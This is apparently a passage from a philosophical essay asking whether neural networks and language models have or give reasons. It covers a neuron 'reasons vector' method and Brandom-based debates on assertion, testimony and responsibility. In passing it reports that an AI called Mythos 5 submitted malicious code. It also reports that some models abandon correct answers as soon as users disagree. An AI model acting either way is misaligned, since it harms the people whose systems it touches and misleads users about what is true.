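strength = ½ log (odds of A afterwards / odds of A before).

A positive strength means the neuron supports A, and a negative strength means it counts against A. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, the neuron's vector is (2, 1, 0, −1), and A is true in the first two.

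| Case | Activation x | e^x | Is A true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | No |
| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | No |

The probability of A starts at 0.5 and rises to (7.39 + 2.72) / 11.48, or about 0.88. The odds start at 1 and rise to exactly e², so the strength is ½ log e², which is 1.

The same neuron also supports the proposition that is true in cases 1 and 3, but with a strength of only 0.5. This is useful because neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things, and a method that gave each neuron a single meaning would misdescribe them. To interpret a group of neurons, researchers add their vectors. A second neuron with the vector (−2, −1, 0, 1) would cancel the first, and the probability of A would stay at 0.5.

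When the cases are equally likely, the strength compares the average of e^x over the cases where A is true with the average over the cases where A is false. A neuron therefore supports the propositions that tend to be true when it is most active.

### Tests on a digit classifier

Hornischer and Leitgeb tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. They calculated the vectors from 1,024 image-label pairs not used in training. Neurons in the early layers had fairly low strengths, while some in the later layers strongly supported or opposed particular digits. As expected, each of the ten output neurons strongly supported its own digit.

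They then tested whether these strengths matched what the neurons did by intervening on the last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons. In the first test, they took images of a given digit, say 3, and found the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against 3. They replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 3a, where m was its average activation. For example, a neuron with an average of 1 and a current activation of −2 would change to 7. The test succeeded if the network stopped classifying the image as a 3. This happened 100% of the time for every digit except 1.

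The second test was harder. It measured how often the network classified images of other digits as 3s after a similar change (using m − 5a) to the 20 neurons that most strongly supported 3. The success rate was about 60% for every digit except 3, 4 and 9.

The first result is weak evidence, because large changes to 20 of 128 neurons might well alter the network's answer whichever neurons were changed. The second is much better evidence, because if the changes had merely scrambled the network's answer, it would have been the chosen digit no more than about one time in nine. However, Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons or with an untrained network. Picking the neurons that were most active for each digit might also have worked about as well, since the strength formula measures something very similar.

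The researchers ran a related test on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 91.2% accuracy. They changed the 5 neurons that most strongly supported one verdict and set the 5 that most opposed it to their average values. This turned 97.9% of the correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones and 98.6% of the correct "negative" answers into "positive" ones. These changes were in the model's last layer, just before it chose a word, so they may have altered the answer itself rather than anything the answer was based on.

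The strengths can also be used in training a network. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained one digit classifier in the usual way and another with an extra penalty whenever an output neuron gave only weak support to its own digit. Both were more than 99% accurate on ordinary images. When the researchers added noise designed to fool the networks, the one trained with the penalty was more accurate, at 78.6% against 69.9% at one noise level and 44.6% against 27.1% at a higher one.

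A network with better reasons is not necessarily harder to fool. A different penalty, which rewarded output neurons for having nearly the ideal vector for their digit, raised the success rate on the harder intervention test to well above 90% for every digit except 2. By the first measure, this network had the best reasons, but it was no more resistant to noise. Hornischer and Leitgeb call the relationship nontrivial, and it seems too early to say that improving the vectors makes a network more robust.

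### Being a reason and having one

A thermometer has a reasons vector too. Suppose four equally likely patients have temperatures of 39, 38, 37 and 36 degrees, a fever means 38 or more, and a thermometer records how far each temperature is above 37. Its vector is (2, 1, 0, −1), the same as the neuron's in the earlier example, and it supports with strength 1 the proposition that the patient has a fever. If the thermometer also displays the word "fever" whenever the reading reaches 38, it also passes the intervention tests, because changing the reading changes the display every time.

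The reading gives the nurse a reason to believe that the patient has a fever, but the thermometer does not *have* that reason, since it believes nothing. So a neuron's vector cannot by itself show that the network has a reason, even when interventions confirm the vector's effects. The theory behind the method supports the same conclusion. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason as a propositional attitude, something an agent needs before it can believe a proposition. But the probabilities that change when they calculate a strength are ones they chose themselves, by treating all the cases as equally likely. The calculation does not show that the network has or revises any such probabilities.

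The method also needs some care when used to explain what a state is a reason *for*, because a vector covers all the chosen cases together rather than the individual patient's case. The thermometer supports "fever" with a strength of 1 even while it reads 36, which is evidence against a fever. People can use the vector to interpret a high or low reading, but they still have to look at the reading.

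The strengths also depend on the units of measurement. If the thermometer recorded degrees Fahrenheit above 98.6, its vector would be (3.6, 1.8, 0, −1.8) and its strength would be 1.8, but it would give the nurse no better evidence. Leitgeb's theory leaves the overall scale open, so this is no objection to the mathematics, but it does affect comparisons between neurons. In many networks, engineers can double everything that goes into a hidden neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it, which changes the neuron's strengths but none of the network's outputs.

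The choice of cases matters even more. In an invented example, a neuron in the scan classifier has an activation of 2 when a scan has a metal marker in the corner and 0 when it doesn't. If the researchers choose cases in which 90% of scans with tumours have the marker and only 10% of the others do, the neuron supports "tumour" with a strength of about 0.71. If they choose cases in which the marker is equally common in both groups, the strength is zero. Both results are correct for the cases chosen. A neuron's vector can therefore identify something that is a reason to suspect a tumour at one hospital but not at another.

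It is not obvious that a system needs language to have a reason. A doctor gives sneezing less weight as a sign of flu when the patient has hay fever. Similarly, a scan classifier could, without using words, discount a bright patch when other parts of the image showed that the scanner was faulty. A thermometer under a hot lamp cannot discount its own reading in this way. McDowell would reply that the classifier was not treating the patch as a reason, because it could not ask whether it ought to rely on the patch. On his strict use of the phrase, the classifier, like the deer, would remain outside the space of reasons.

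## Whether giving reasons requires an agent who can be held responsible

Unlike McDowell's deer, a language model can write an answer when a doctor asks whether it was right to rely on a bright patch in a scan, and it can defend that answer or take it back. Some philosophers still deny that it gives reasons, because they think giving a reason means making oneself answerable for what one has said, an idea they take mainly from Robert Brandom.

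### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom (2018) explains what a sentence means by its role in reasoning, not by what it represents. What a person asserts can "both serve as and stand in need of reasons". Suppose a radiologist says that there is a tumour in the left lung. She commits herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it, for instance that the lung is not healthy, and she may not also say that the scan is clear. Anyone may ask how she knows. If she has no good answer, she loses her entitlement to the claim, although she remains committed to it until she withdraws it. She has also licensed other people to use the claim as a premise. If a surgeon plans an operation because of it and someone asks for his grounds, he can refer that person to the radiologist.

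Brandom calls tracking these commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". Other people may attribute commitments to a speaker that she hasn't noticed, because what follows from a claim depends on what else she accepts. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, gives Brandom's example of a red berry, whose color suggests that it is ripe if it is a raspberry but unripe if it is a blackberry.

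Assertions also commit people to actions. In another of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire. He isn't going to grab his favourite toy and run, so he doesn't really mean what he says.

### What a listener may infer from a parrot

Brandom describes a parrot that squawks "That is red!" at red things as reliably as a person would say it. He holds that the squawk can mean something to us but means nothing to the parrot, which does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green. A listener may treat the squawk as a signal, like one from a photocell that responds to red light, but she cannot use what the parrot said as a premise, because it has not made a claim.

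A listener who infers from a parrot's squawk that something red is nearby can also infer that it is coloured and not green. If someone doubts her, she can't refer them to the parrot and has to defend the claim herself by citing the bird's record. So a squawk differs from testimony in who has to answer for the claim, but it isn't necessarily worse evidence. If the parrot is right 99% of the time and a colour-blind friend is right 80% of the time, the squawk is better evidence than the friend's word.

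### The argument for a testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's account to argue that machines do not testify. Their argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to do something for which other people can hold one responsible.
2. People cannot hold machines responsible for what they do.
3. Therefore, machines do not assert anything or testify to it.
4. Only a claim that someone answers for can justify a belief or an action.
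5. Therefore, a machine's output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything, and can serve as a justification only if a person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady don't state the fourth step separately, but their conclusion does not follow without it.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second step. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine it feeling remorse and suffering punishment. They think we recognise remorse in people's faces, voices and movements, and that nothing would count as recognising it in an object like a filing cabinet. They admit that this account is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would serve their argument as well.

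"Responsible" has more than one sense here, and asserting seems to require being answerable for a claim, which may take less than full moral responsibility. A five-year-old who says that the kettle is boiling is not fully responsible for her actions, and no court would punish her for a mistake. But one can ask her how she knows, and she can say that she heard it whistle. A company has no face to show remorse with, but it can make a claim about its product, retract it and pay damages. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a child will grow into a responsible adult and that a company acts through people. Even so, a reason to deny that machines are fit for punishment might not be a reason to deny that they can assert.

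The fourth step is a bigger problem, because a machine's outputs can be evidence even if nobody vouches for the machine. Sparrow and Flenady say that such outputs are "evidentially worthless". Imagine a sailor alone on an island who finds a machine that displays either a sun or a cloud every morning. She doesn't know who made it or what it is for, but she keeps a record, and on 290 of the first 300 days the picture matches the weather. When it displays a cloud the next morning, she has a good reason to bring in her firewood.

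Sparrow and Flenady would allow the sailor to rely on this record and would hold her responsible for doing so. That is right, but the same is true whenever she forms a belief from evidence, such as when she counts a tree's rings to work out its age. Her taking responsibility did not turn either the rings or the machine's display into evidence. She can responsibly vouch for the machine only because its outputs have been a good guide to the weather. If they were worthless until someone vouched for them, a long record of them could not support vouching.

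Sparrow and Flenady could still argue from what people can say to one another, using McDowell's distinction between a justification and an excuse, which they mention. If a doctor is asked to justify a diagnosis and says only "the machine said so", she has offered an excuse. To justify the diagnosis, she must say why the machine should be relied on. This seems right, and it fits the earlier conclusion that a user needs some evidence that a system is reliable. But she would then be justifying the diagnosis by the machine's record rather than by anyone's willingness to answer for it.

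They also suggest that people overlook the testimony gap because nearly every machine we use comes with an assurance from a manufacturer or a regulator, so we are really relying on those people. This is true of most thermometers, but the assurance helps because it gives us information about how well the thermometer works. A nurse who had tested the thermometer herself would not need the assurance.

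One can therefore accept the first three steps and still count outputs as evidence. When a guard dog barks at a stranger before anyone in the house has heard him, its owner sensibly locks the door, though nobody thinks the dog has made a claim it must defend. Similarly, a doctor can cite the classifier's flag together with the patient's temperature and the sounds she heard through a stethoscope, but she makes the diagnosis and answers for it. The flag is harder to check than the temperature because she can't take a second reading with another instrument, so she depends more on the classifier's record.

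### What vouching adds

According to Sparrow and Flenady, a person can vouch for a machine without a complete explanation of how it works. It may be enough that she has seen it perform reliably over time and that her peers trust her judgment. They compare the standards for vouching to common law, in which each judge answers to earlier judges and to later ones, who may overturn the decision. A community may likewise decide that it was wrong to rely on a certain machine, so Sparrow and Flenady think people can only ever "plaster over" the testimony gap.

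Vouching for an AI system's output gives people someone to question and blame, but it doesn't always give them more evidence that the output is correct. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act. Perhaps they could, but a manager who announces that she takes responsibility for all of a program's outputs doesn't make the program more accurate. Her announcement is evidence of accuracy only if she would be unlikely to make it about an inaccurate program.

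A company's promise to pay for its program's wrong answers can be evidence of how reliable the company believes the program is. Suppose the company earns £5 for each answer and promises to pay £1,000 for each wrong one. If a share p of the answers are wrong, it pays an average of £1,000p per answer, so it loses money when p is more than 0.005. A user who sees the promise, and has no reason to think that the company is foolish or about to go bankrupt, can infer that the company believes fewer than one answer in 200 is wrong.

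Sometimes people need someone to answer for an output even if it is good evidence. Sparrow and Flenady discuss a military program that only lists targets, which soldiers then attack as a matter of routine. They point out that this is no less troubling than a weapon that fires by itself, and see it as a case of the testimony gap. But a soldier might have excellent evidence that the list was accurate. The objection would then be that people are being killed without anyone having properly decided that they should be. That is a moral objection to acting on the list, and it doesn't affect the list's value as evidence.

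It can also be unfair to make someone vouch for a program's output. If a hospital requires doctors to sign every report a program writes, but gives them no time or means to check the reports, patients will have someone to blame when something goes wrong. Sparrow and Flenady rightly warn that people may become responsible in this way for claims they were in no position to vouch for.

### Language models that revise what they have said

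The comparison with a parrot is less convincing for language models. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and cannot be green at the same time, but they reply that it can't stop at a red traffic light or be held responsible for failing to stop. However, a language model can control other software, as Mythos 5 did when it submitted malicious code, and engineers could connect one to a car's brakes. The argument therefore has to rest on responsibility rather than an inability to act.

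Muhammad tested whether a model takes responsibility for its claims by treating a short conversation as a series of moves in Brandom's scorekeeping. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, and that these companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that governments should regulate them, not ban them.

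Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that these were serious concerns and said they strengthened the case for regulation. It still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that adopting these terms gave the model new commitments. If companies manipulate lonely people into using the product, the model's appeal to free choice is weaker, and it neither revised that appeal nor explained why the comparison with social media still held.

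Finally, Muhammad told the model to assume that studies over long periods had found AI companions harmful, making users considerably more withdrawn from other people and damaging their mental health. The model replied that this would conflict with its earlier claims and make a ban easier to defend. But it mostly wrote about what would follow "if the data showed" serious harm, and never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false. He concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise a view without clearly revising its own.

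It is not clear that the model should have responded differently. Muhammad had made the studies up, so they gave no new evidence about the world, and a careful person would also have answered conditionally. Real studies of this kind would not have contradicted the claim about comfort either, because something can comfort people and still harm them overall, as alcohol does to many. A better test would use a mistake that the model could not reasonably defend. If it answered that 91 was prime, the experimenter could point out that 7 × 13 = 91, see whether it withdrew the claim, and then check whether it still relied on the claim later in the conversation.

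Muhammad accepts that the test was small and that many people would have answered much as Claude did. But he argues that a human speaker belongs to a practice in which others can remind her of what she said last week and expect her to correct it. He thinks Claude is not bound by its earlier answers in this way. He may well be right, but his test doesn't support the claim, because three prompts in a row cannot show what happens after the conversation.

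### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models only behave as if they followed the rules of reasoning. He draws on a problem that Brandom takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If following a rule just meant behaving regularly, a regular mistake would be impossible, and a child who always says "goed" instead of "went" would be following her own rule perfectly. But following a rule can't always require looking up an instruction, because applying that instruction would require a further rule, and so on without end. Brandom's solution is that rules exist in practices where people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect.

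Sambrotta thinks that children learn to speak by joining a practice in which speakers must answer for what they say, and that adults treat a child as answerable in this way when they correct her. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and Sambrotta holds that even after training on human feedback it still responds to statistical norms. He calls its outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of a claim but commit nobody to anything. He also rejects the suggestion that the model speaks on someone else's behalf, as a press officer does, because there is usually no identifiable person it could be speaking for.

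Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Brandom's work. They argue that negative feedback in training is a form of sanction, which Brandom thinks can help establish norms. In the standard method described earlier, the scoring network compares two answers at a time. If the answer that the annotators preferred scores r₁ and the other scores r₂, the scoring network's error is

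−ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))].

The error is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. How often people write either sentence doesn't affect the error. A model that learned from its texts to say that goldfish have a three-second memory could learn from these scores to stop saying it. This training therefore distinguishes what people often say from what annotators think they ought to say, a distinction missing from Sambrotta's description. The old patterns keep some influence because developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier outputs.

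People can train a dog by rewarding and correcting it, but that doesn't make the dog capable of asserting anything. Sambrotta's best point is about how the people doing the correcting regard the learner. A parent who says "No, that's a cow" treats the child as having made a claim, while an annotator who ranks two answers may only be sorting better texts from worse ones. But if that is the crucial difference, it lies in how people treat the model, and a user who asks Claude to defend its answer already treats it more the way the parent treats the child.

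Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth, for a language model, is what emerges as correct from its exchanges with people. This is harder to accept, because if every annotator believed the myth that goldfish remember things for only three seconds, the model's repeating it would count as correct even though the myth would still be false. Their account of sanctions does not depend on this proposal. They leave open whether language models are what Brandom calls sapient, meaning able to use concepts in reasoning.

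Brandom distinguishes sapience from sentience, the awareness that animals have of their surroundings. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) for the proposal that it does not. One argument for this proposal is that inferentialists explain even the meaning of colour words by inferences. A system that has never seen anything can still work out that if a ball is red, the light is good and Ann is looking at the ball, then Ann sees that it is red. The system cannot report a colour by looking, but neither can a blind person, who can still assert that blood is red and give reasons for saying so.

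Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also argues from Brandom's theory that any AI system able to give and ask for reasons belongs in the space of reasons. He doesn't think the extreme complexity of neural networks rules this out. Sambrotta could accept this and still deny that any current model really gives reasons, so they disagree mostly about what giving reasons requires.

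### Whether the answer depends on the theory

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks such disputes persist because people agree about what language models do but disagree about what else speaking requires. When a model writes that the capital of France is Paris, a follower of Paul Grice asks whether the model intended its reader to believe this by recognising that intention. Proponents of other theories ask whether the word "Paris" has the right causal connection to the city, or whether evolution gave the mechanism that produced it a suitable function. Brandom's followers ask what role the sentence plays in reasoning.

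Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning depends on certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. By contrast, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states, and that language models probably capture important parts of it.

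Leighton suggests describing what the models do without first choosing a theory. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the replica tower there. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, because the model adjusts its outputs to the standards of conversation. He denies that current models have norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise her claims as her own commitments. A model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia will apologise when corrected, but it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

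The distinction between adjusting to a norm and taking responsibility under it is useful, but Leighton makes two claims about it that are hard to combine. He says that the lack of norm-responsibility is not a deficiency that better engineering could remedy. He also says that his analysis covers current systems and does not show what artificial systems could never achieve. The best way to reconcile these claims is to treat the distinction as conceptual and the question of which systems take responsibility as empirical, so that engineering could change the answer to that question.

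The choice of theory also matters less to the doctor than to the philosopher. On Grice's theory, a man who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic doesn't mean anything by it, and neither does a smoke alarm by its noise. But the alarm, unlike the tic, is reliably connected with smoke, so people should leave the building when they hear it. This is consistent with every theory Leighton discusses.

### Memory, sanctions and recognition

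Critics have proposed at least three features a language model would need to give reasons: a lasting memory of its commitments, liability to sanctions, and recognition by others as a speaker.

Engineers could supply much of the memory. A program could record every claim a model makes and the grounds it gives, compare each new claim with earlier ones, and require the model to withdraw one when two conflict. It could also notify everyone who had relied on the withdrawn claim, which few human speakers do. Leighton objects that retrieving an earlier statement is not the same as owning it, which would require the model to identify the statement as its own, treat it as a constraint, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. The program could bring about the first two, at least in the model's outputs.

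Memory is probably not the crucial feature, though. A man with severe amnesia can tell a visitor that it is raining, point to the window when she doubts it, and forget the exchange ten minutes later. He has still made an assertion, and the visitor can keep track of what it commits him to. Memory isn't enough either. An airline's booking system stores every seat assignment and prevents double bookings, but it doesn't claim anything.

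Some sanctions already exist. Developers retrain models that give bad answers, and users stop relying on them. A legislature could also require a model to have its own insurance fund to compensate people harmed by its false statements. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that none of this is punishment, because the model doesn't suffer. But the ordinary penalty for unreliable speakers is loss of credibility, which works by changing what other people are willing to believe, whether or not the speaker minds. Being subject to sanctions can't be enough for giving reasons, since a trained dog is subject to them too. Legal liability isn't necessary, as the example of the five-year-old by the kettle shows.

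Recognition matters more in Brandom's theory, and it must be mutual. On his account, a man who thinks he is good at chess has the status of a good player only if people he regards as good players recognise him as one. Similarly, *Asymmetric Communication* holds that scorekeeping requires participants who assess and are accountable to one another.

People could supply their half of this relationship by treating a model's statements as its commitments, but the model would have to supply the other half by treating their objections as having authority. Recognising the model as responsible would not give it that ability. At the least, a good objection must have a lasting effect on what the model says and does, and a bad one must not. Engineers can train for this and measure it, but current models do it unevenly. Some abandon a correct answer as soon as a user disagrees, regardless of whether the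 objection is good.

Brandom's followers will continue to disagree about whether a model that passed every such test would really recognise anyone's authority or only behave as though it did. Leighton thinks recognition requires self-awareness, and no test of outputs can settle whether a system has that. But scorekeepers rarely settle it about one another either. They judge a speaker by whether she answers challenges and keeps to her corrections. On the more practical reading of Brandom, a model that reliably did both, among people who treated it as a speaker, would be giving reasons.

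People might still decide not to treat it as one. Muhammad warns that explanations from a system that can't be held responsible can shift responsibility away from the institutions that use it. Suppose Lucie's bank said that its model, not the bank, had claimed that her income was too low. Lucie could challenge the model and might get it to withdraw the claim, but nobody would have to compensate her for the house she lost in the meantime. A law could prevent this by keeping the bank liable for the model's statements, just as an employer can be liable for what an employee says to customers.
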